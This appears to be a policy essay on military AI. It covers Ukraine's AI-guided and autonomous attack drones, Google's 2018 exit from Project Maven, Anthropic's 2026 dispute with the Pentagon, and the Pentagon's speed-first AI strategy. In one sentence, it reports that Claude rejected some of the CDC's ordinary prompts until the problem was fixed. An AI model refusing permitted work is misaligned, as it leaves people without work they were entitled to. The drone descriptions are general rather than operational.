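Few countries would risk more than Ukraine by restricting military AI. It has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. Its main AI weapon is a small attack drone that a pilot flies by radio until the target is in view. The drone can then steer itself into the target even if the radio link fails, an ability called terminal guidance. Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets, but on a much smaller scale, and there is less evidence that it needs them.

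### How terminal guidance works

The standard attack drone at the front is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small aircraft with four propellers and an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles that show live video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can't pick out the pilot's signal and often crashes.

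According to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200–300 metres, so Ukrainian pilots lose control of their drones just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes moving vehicles hard to hit. Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

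Terminal guidance adds a small computer to the drone. Once the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, one program tracks it from frame to frame while another controls the flight. Neither program needs a radio link. If the link still works, the pilot can usually correct the drone's course or call off the attack.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a drone that can steer itself for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had extended the range of its system from 400 to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. A longer range helps against stronger jammers but also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to stop the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

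A person still chooses the target, so this kind of drone is not an autonomous weapon. It is more like the homing missiles that the Pentagon exempts from its special review.

The difference can be less clear in practice. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot whose guidance system recognises cars and motorcycles and adjusts his aim towards them. On an empty road this only makes him more accurate, but in traffic the software might direct the drone at a different car from the one he meant.

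### Better odds of a hit

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse that Russian drone pilots were using near the border. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American commission that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. The Bumblebee lost contact with its pilot on the way down but still hit the building.

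One attack proves little, and the broader figures come from different sources and measure different things. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats an estimate that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, published his own records in War on the Rocks.

| What the figure covers | Hit rate | Origin |
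|---|---|---|
| Drones without guidance | 10–20% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees, CSIS, 2025 |
| Highly skilled pilots without guidance | 30–50% | Front-line operators, CSIS, 2025 |
| Manually flown drones | 30–50% | Unnamed official, GZERO Media, 2024 |
| Flights by Jajcay's team | 43% | His own records, War on the Rocks |
| The same, plus requests the team declined as hopeless | 20–30% | His own records, War on the Rocks |
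| Drones with terminal guidance | 70–80% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees, CSIS, 2025 |

The 70–80% figure is the least certain. Many of the people who supplied it make these drones or want more of them, and nobody has published a trial comparing guided and unguided drones against the same targets. Technicians in one Ukrainian brigade told The New York Times that AI-assisted weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be right, because guidance helps most when there is heavy jamming or the pilot is inexperienced, while a good pilot with a clear signal can aim for the weakest part of a tank. CSIS also counts a strike as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", even though such a strike may not destroy the target.

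Terminal guidance would be worth buying even if it helped much less than its makers say. The Fourth Law puts the cost of its module at $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 and hits 43% of the time without guidance, as in Jajcay's records, a $100 module would pay for itself by raising the hit rate to 52%. According to the interviewees, one or two drones with guidance can do work that used to take eight or nine, which is a far larger gain.

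### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Ukraine seems to have fallen well short of that. In December 2025 The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were still far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by then, a small number compared with the several million drones Ukraine makes each year, though dozens of other systems were also in use.

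No reliable public figure exists for the share of Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance in 2026, but the technology has clearly spread. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026. The medium-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly that spring. According to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), by May one Ukrainian corps was flying so many Hornets, a medium-range type with AI targeting, that they occasionally crossed paths.

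Mykhailo Fedorov is the source of some of the most quoted figures. As defence minister, he said Ukraine had ordered 300% more medium-range attack drones in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Hell is beginning'*. In September he said drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers drones of every kind, so it does not show what share used AI. By then President Volodymyr Zelensky had dismissed him, and he was launching a defence technology venture to replace soldiers with machines (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). He therefore had both a business and a political interest in the claim.

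### Copying and countering

Ukrainian engineers developed terminal guidance largely because Russian jamming was bringing down so many drones. It doesn't help against the nets both armies hang to catch drones or the cages they weld over their vehicles. Both armies also use decoys and camouflage that can fool recognition software, so developers have to keep retraining it on new footage.

Russia was using similar guidance by November 2025, little more than a year after Ukraine's first large order. Russian specialists had taken apart a captured Bumblebee and predicted that its uses would expand. CSIS found that either side could copy the other's hardware within weeks, which is why Ukrainian companies encrypt their software. But encryption can't stop Russian engineers from writing their own software, and Ukrainian developers rely heavily on image-recognition software that is free and publicly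 available.

The computers are also easy to get. Investigators have found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, in several Russian weapons. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track what resellers do. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile. The module was made in March 2025, three years after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions.

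Both armies also get around jamming while keeping the pilot in control, by sending the signal through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that the share of the Guard's drones with such cables has risen from about 20% to 70%. Russia used fibre-optic drones, along with glide bombs and other weapons, to attack Ukrainian supply routes. ISW judges in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that these attacks probably helped Russian troops advance near Pokrovsk.

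Fibre-optic drones weaken the claim that Ukraine could beat jamming only with AI. But the cable can snag or break, and it limits how far a drone can fly, so it is no use to a Hornet looking for lorries 100 miles behind the front.

None of these inventions gave either side a lead that lasted much more than a year. A year is still long enough to matter in a war, because an army whose drones crash while the enemy's get through may lose a town before it catches up. Copying is fast enough that Ukraine has good reason to keep improving its drones, but none of them is likely to bring lasting superiority.

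### Drones that choose their own targets

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut in 2024. Ten drones flew towards Russian positions with no link to a pilot, set to attack whatever they recognised. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes his account as the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers.

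Fedorov told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested another such drone in strikes on occupied Crimea but was not mass-producing it. In that interview, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he said it was one of the technologies he might work on if he joined a private company.

The best-documented civilian deaths from a self-guiding drone involve a Russian one. On 6 July 2026 it killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators think its operators programmed it to fly to the station and select a target there on its own. They say its software was trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it.

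Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence in the New York Times report on the attack. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so they could read its code and see what it was meant to attack. The evidence comes from a government at war with Russia. Reporters saw wreckage from two similar drones, but the article did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three people.

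The attack shows that an autonomous drone can fail near civilians, but it doesn't show that a human pilot would have been safer. Russian forces chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and Russian pilots have often hunted civilians with drones they steer themselves. A pilot with a working video link could at least have seen the building and the people and turned away.

### Mistakes and safeguards

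Nobody has published a count of how often Ukraine's guided drones hit the wrong vehicle, friendly troops or civilians. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a drone that loses its link stops sending video, and an army at war has little reason to publicise its errors. Such mistakes are easy to imagine. One Ukrainian system described by CSIS can recognise infantry, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan does not reveal who is inside. During a NORDA demonstration, the pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the software briefly offered to lock on to it.

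According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target, but Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The tests in Crimea suggest that the ministry makes exceptions, at least for experiments. When drones use terminal guidance, pilots still choose the target, but Ukraine accepts that they may be unable to cancel the attack.

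Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls human oversight of this kind "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. His criticism applies better to software that suggests targets than to a pilot who finds and marks a tank. The criticism will become more serious as recognition software does more of the searching.

Ukrainian officials justify the drones mainly by the danger of losing the war. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Russia has many more soldiers, and its Rubicon unit specialises in hunting drone pilots. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025), Fedorov argued that more autonomy would let pilots work from distant cities. Remote control through a relay could also let them work from farther away, as long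 as the signal got through.

Some of the engineers are uneasy. Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA, said, "I think we created the monster". He continues the work because of the war, and often visits a military cemetery in Lviv that was full by December 2025, with almost 1,300 graves. Zelensky has warned the UN that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Would restraint have been worse?

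Holding back on terminal guidance was very probably riskier for Ukraine than deploying it. Russia was already attacking and was developing the same technology, so Ukraine could do little to encourage restraint by example. The security dilemma hardly applied, because Russia had already invaded and Ukraine did not risk provoking an invasion by deploying the technology. Even a modest improvement in the hit rate would save drones, and fewer pilots would have to work within range of Russian weapons.

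The added harm is also likely to be small when a pilot has chosen a military target near the front, where few civilians remain. Commanders whose drones fail may send more drones or fire artillery instead, so a ban on terminal guidance would have protected civilians only if Ukraine had not attacked at all without it.

A better hit rate doesn't prove that AI improved Ukraine's outcome in the war, and Russia continued to gain ground in some places while Ukraine was adopting the technology. But a country fighting for survival doesn't need proof that a weapon will be decisive before adopting it, if the weapon is cheap, useful and no more dangerous to civilians than those it already uses.

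The case for drones that choose their own targets is weaker. In the Bakhmut test, they hit a truck and a couple of soldiers, and there are no published results from Crimea. These weapons might still be valuable far behind the front, where no cable or reliable radio link can reach, but they would also encounter more civilian lorries there. Machines that intercept Russia's long-range attack drones in the air are easier to justify because there are no bystanders near their targets, though falling wreckage can still kill people.

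### States at peace

A country not under attack risks much less by waiting. It can test a drone for another year without losing territory, and deploying thousands of autonomous drones may alarm a neighbour that had no plan to attack. Finland or Estonia might reasonably feel more threatened than Spain, but even they have time for trials that Ukraine had to carry out in combat.

Smith and MacDonald argued that some of the data AI systems need comes only from using them. The war in Ukraine supports this claim, but it also suggests that a country can learn from another country's use. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine will let up to 12 British defence companies train AI on five million frames of combat footage, inside a protected system that the data cannot leave. Britain can therefore improve its software without first sending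 its own drones to war.

The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it in Ukraine. Skydio's staff then visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build a drone that resists jamming. An army that had stored the X2 for a future war would have discovered the problem in its first battle. The X2 failed because it was designed for a different kind of enemy, not because of rules on autonomy.

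Ukraine's military says battlefield technology changes every few months, so large stocks of today's AI drones might go out of date just as quickly. Factories and trained crews keep their value longer, and a country cannot create them quickly. When Ukraine ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, the company could make only 120 a year.

A government at peace can build that capacity, fit terminal guidance and still require a person to choose every target. If it expects to drop that requirement during an invasion, it should decide beforehand where autonomous drones may fly and what they may attack. Ukraine is testing such drones during a war, before it has an official policy on how to use them.

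## Companies that limit military use: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

An AI company can restrict military use of its products by refusing to sell them or by attaching conditions to the sale. The usual objection is that a competitor will do the same work, so a refusal changes only who gets paid. Google left a Pentagon project in 2018 after its staff protested, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its terms for military customers. The Pentagon found other suppliers in both cases, though it had more trouble doing without Anthropic than it had doing without Google.

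But a company's refusal gives China no advantage either if the army can easily get the same thing elsewhere, so anyone who accuses the company of endangering soldiers by refusing has to show that the army had no easy replacement.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labelled images to pick out vehicles, people and buildings, so analysts would know where to look. Google said it was helping the Pentagon use TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, on unclassified footage, and that the work was not for offensive purposes.

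Most of Google's employees learned about the contract in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. They also anticipated the replacement argument, replying that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement did not make the work any less risky for Google. Their point concerned Google's reputation and its users' trust, so it holds even if the Pentagon can get the same work from another company. About a dozen employees resigned.

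Robert Work, who had created Maven as deputy secretary of defense, replied that better analysis of drone video could also save the lives of Americans, allies and civilians. But on 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Greene had put the contract's value at $9 million, but internal emails obtained by journalists showed that colleagues had hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

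A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. These principles might not have barred Maven itself, because the principal purpose of software that marks vehicles in a video is not to injure people, even if someone later bombs those vehicles.

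In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

### What Google's refusal changed

Maven continued without Google. Microsoft and Amazon took on some of the work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the software that became the centre of the project. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. By 2026 the Pentagon was using Maven to suggest targets for air strikes on Iran. Google's protesters had correctly predicted this kind of use, but as their critics had argued, Google could not stop it by leaving.

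There is no public evidence that Google's departure delayed Maven much. The company gave nine months' notice, and many other firms knew how to train image-recognition software by 2018. The Pentagon could also keep using Google's TensorFlow software, since anyone can download it.

The effect on wider norms is harder to judge. An advisory board under Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt drafted five ethical principles for AI, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The protest probably added to the pressure for them, but the Pentagon had other reasons, including a need to persuade engineers to work with it. Other companies did not follow Google's example. Microsoft publicly promised to keep supplying the armed forces, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

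Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a blog post that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. Google replaced the restriction with a commitment to responsible deployment, promising human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

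Hassabis and Manyika did not explain how the old pledge had helped any rival country, and it probably hadn't, since other American companies had supplied the Pentagon throughout. But the pledge had become more expensive for Google, which risked losing business to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of 2024 all three had opened their models to American defence work.

### Anthropic's two limits

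When Anthropic's dispute with the armed forces began, American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, the company's general-purpose model, since 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that until recently Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, and relies mainly on facts that neither side disputes.

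Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

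In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy memo required "any lawful use" wording in all of the department's AI contracts.

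Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats rested on contradictory assumptions about whether the Pentagon could do without Claude.

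Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

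According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), three other leading laboratories had been negotiating their own terms that month. In an open letter supporting Amodei, quoted by Fortune (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". This resembles a prisoner's dilemma among suppliers. A company that refuses alone loses the contract and may achieve nothing, but if the companies had all refused, the Pentagon would have had no good substitute.

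### Should a supplier set limits?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), first published by The New York Times, reports that Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles. It also reports that Anthropic had originally presented 25 pages of restrictions. Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and can vote that president out, but they have no such power over Amodei.

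The Pentagon also feared that the limits could delay officers in an emergency. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer under attack should not have to do that. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Thayer sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

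A model's refusals can get in the way of government work. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it was rejecting some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The evidence about military operations is weaker. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use its executive had questioned, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The two sides could also have dealt with the telephone call by agreeing in advance on emergency exceptions.

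The Raytheon comparison works better against Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare than against its limit on mass surveillance. Missile makers tell their customers when a weapon is unreliable, and Amodei's case against using Claude for autonomous warfare was largely a warning of this kind. But a contractual ban, unlike a warning, takes the decision away from the buyer. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and a better model would make that problem worse.

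Without such limits, though, the executive branch decides for itself what "lawful" means, often in secret. A president can also have the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons rewritten. Congress and the courts can still impose limits, so a supplier is not the only possible check. But nobody can challenge a use they don't know about, and Congress is slow. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss who should have the authority to set limits. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wants Congress to write them into law.

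That would answer the objection about democracy and also last longer. Google's managers dropped their weapons pledge after less than seven years without having to ask anyone outside the company.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The dispute is about whether the government, besides declining to buy Claude itself, may bar its contractors from using Claude in their military work. Neither court has ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude.

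| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocked the designation under the older law, and the orders of 27 February, while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Set aside the designation under the older law |
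| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The older law concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a danger to national security. In it, Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" on a new contract.

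The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Replacing it with a competitor's model therefore leaves the military with the same technical uncertainty, and the remaining difference was whether the Pentagon trusted the supplier.

The Washington judges read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's training shapes how every new version of Claude behaves, and the judges thought the military could not be expected to keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

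Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law covers deliberate subversion, not a company that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has overturned several rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

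The designation makes refusing far more expensive than it was in 2018. Google gave up a contract and some future business, while Anthropic told the court in California that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. A company that expects such losses may accept terms it would otherwise reject, so the threat makes it easier for the government to replace a company that refuses.

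### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 1 May 2026, just over two months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for the military's most classified networks rose from one to eight. By August, officials told The New York Times that close to 100% of the military systems that had used the government version of Claude had switched to other models. Maven, the project Google had left, had also stopped using Anthropic's tools. The officials said they had recently integrated a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

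They had an interest in making the ban look painless, and a clearance only allows a vendor to compete for the work. But their account is plausible for most office tasks, since several companies sell models that can summarise reports or write code. The arms maker Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one model.

Removing Claude from contractors' products proved harder. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* adds that the Pentagon wanted them gone from the whole department by the end of September. Within about a month, the Air Force told the contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now.

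The Air Force linked its new instructions to the court cases, and a Pentagon official called them temporary, so the reversal does not clearly show technical difficulty. There was engineering work involved, however. Trade associations told the court in California that their members would have to rebuild products they sold to the government, and that nobody had explained what to do about products made with Claude's help.

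The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, had the most trouble doing without Anthropic. NSA officials argued that losing Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, would make it much harder to fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American defences and look for openings in foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting it off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

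The inaction argument could also be made against the Pentagon's own ban on Anthropic. Officials quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably 6–12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. If they were right, the Pentagon was giving up part of that lead to punish a supplier that was still willing to sell it Claude for almost every use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made a milder version of this point in Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026), saying that losing access to the best AI could undermine what American forces had gained from using it in real operations.

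The Pentagon's dependence on Mythos may not last long. A few months after the Mythos announcement, the host of the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* was already discussing the hacking abilities of OpenAI's latest model alongside Mythos.

### When a refusal makes a difference

A buyer can replace a supplier quickly when several companies sell nearly the same thing and at least one accepts the buyer's terms. This applies to both image recognition in 2018 and general-purpose chatbots in 2026. Replacement takes longer when engineers have built the product into systems they must then retest, or when one company can do something its competitors cannot. Mythos probably had a lead of months rather than years.

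A company's refusal therefore has the most effect while the company is ahead of its competitors. That is also when the government has the strongest motive to compel it and can most plausibly say that the refusal endangers the country. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting other models for its classified networks, and there is no sign that it prevented either of the uses the company objected to. But it did make the Pentagon defend its terms in public and in court, which Google's quieter departure did not.

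Michael told The New York Times in May that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying too heavily on one AI company. A presidential memorandum of 5 June orders national security agencies to bring in several competing suppliers quickly and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. If the agencies comply, the next company to refuse will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

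## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the air campaign against Iran

Anthropic's two limits were safeguards that a supplier wanted, but the Pentagon also has its own, such as offices that test weapons and work to prevent civilian deaths. In 2025 and 2026 it cut the staff of those offices while ordering faster AI adoption, and in February 2026 it went to war with Iran using AI to help choose targets. These events test the fourth premise of the inaction argument, that safeguards will hold under competitive pressure.

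### The memo of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Pete Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He ordered the recipients to work by the inaction argument that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

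Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what its developers or users intend, while managers often use it for agreement between departments. In either sense, he was telling officials to accept more risk of error so they could move faster.

In terms of the formula in the first section, Hegseth asserted that (q − r) × L is greater than A without estimating any of the four quantities. He named no rival in the unclassified text, and did not say what a rival would gain if the Pentagon took another six months. Classified annexes may contain such estimates. But he also applied one judgement to every use of AI, even though an error in a list of targets may be impossible to fix while one in a draft letter is easy to fix. One of the memo's seven "pace-setting projects" gives three million staff access to commercial AI models. Another develops AI agents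 for tasks that run from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

The memo requires the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for suppliers' newest models to enter service within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they choose suppliers. Testers can find a model's obvious faults in 30 days, but that leaves very little time to learn how it behaves across dozens of military tasks, and they have to start again when the next version appears.

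A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive the Pentagon's own requirements, but not those that Congress wrote into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Unlike Ukraine, the United States was not fighting for survival in January 2026, so it did not face the kind of danger that would justify this tolerance of risk.

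The AI office must also measure how fast each pace-setting project deploys its system and report the results monthly to the deputy secretary. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Impact could include harm from mistakes, but Hegseth did not tell anyone to count mistakes. A manager who skips tests will therefore look more successful than one who spends three extra months on them, until something goes wrong.

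### Fewer people to do the checking

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 looks more balanced. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that it requires agencies to build standard tests and a dedicated test range, and bars companies from disabling or substantially changing a system in service without the government's approval. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. Nguyen thinks the new policy requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to keep its promises about accountability.

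Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the memorandum does not assign the tests to any office or direct money to them. Jordan Kane has advised Congress and the Defense and State departments, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. They find two offices that could run the tests, but both have lost staff.

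The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began building clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a staff who check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that staff cut by about half within seven days, and the testers have since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

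The cuts to civilian protection went deeper. Bloomberg investigated them in September 2026, and the fullest summary is Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter fiercely opposes Trump, and the headline goes further than Bloomberg's findings. According to the summary, Hegseth's orders cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one.

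Competition with China does not obviously explain these cuts. The testing office lost its staff eight months before the AI strategy appeared, and Hegseth justified that decision mainly as a way to save money and remove duplication. So safeguards can disappear without pressure from a rival because leaders think they are wasteful, and the race then gives officials a reason not to rebuild them.

### How AI helped choose targets in Iran

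The American and Israeli air campaign began on 28 February 2026, with the American part named Operation Epic Fury. Central Command relied on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built from the project Google had left in 2018. Maven is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks options for people to decide on. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said it identified the most important targets and helped select weapons for them. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), the New Yorker reported that a person could go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks.

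Claude was part of this system. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Only hours earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it.

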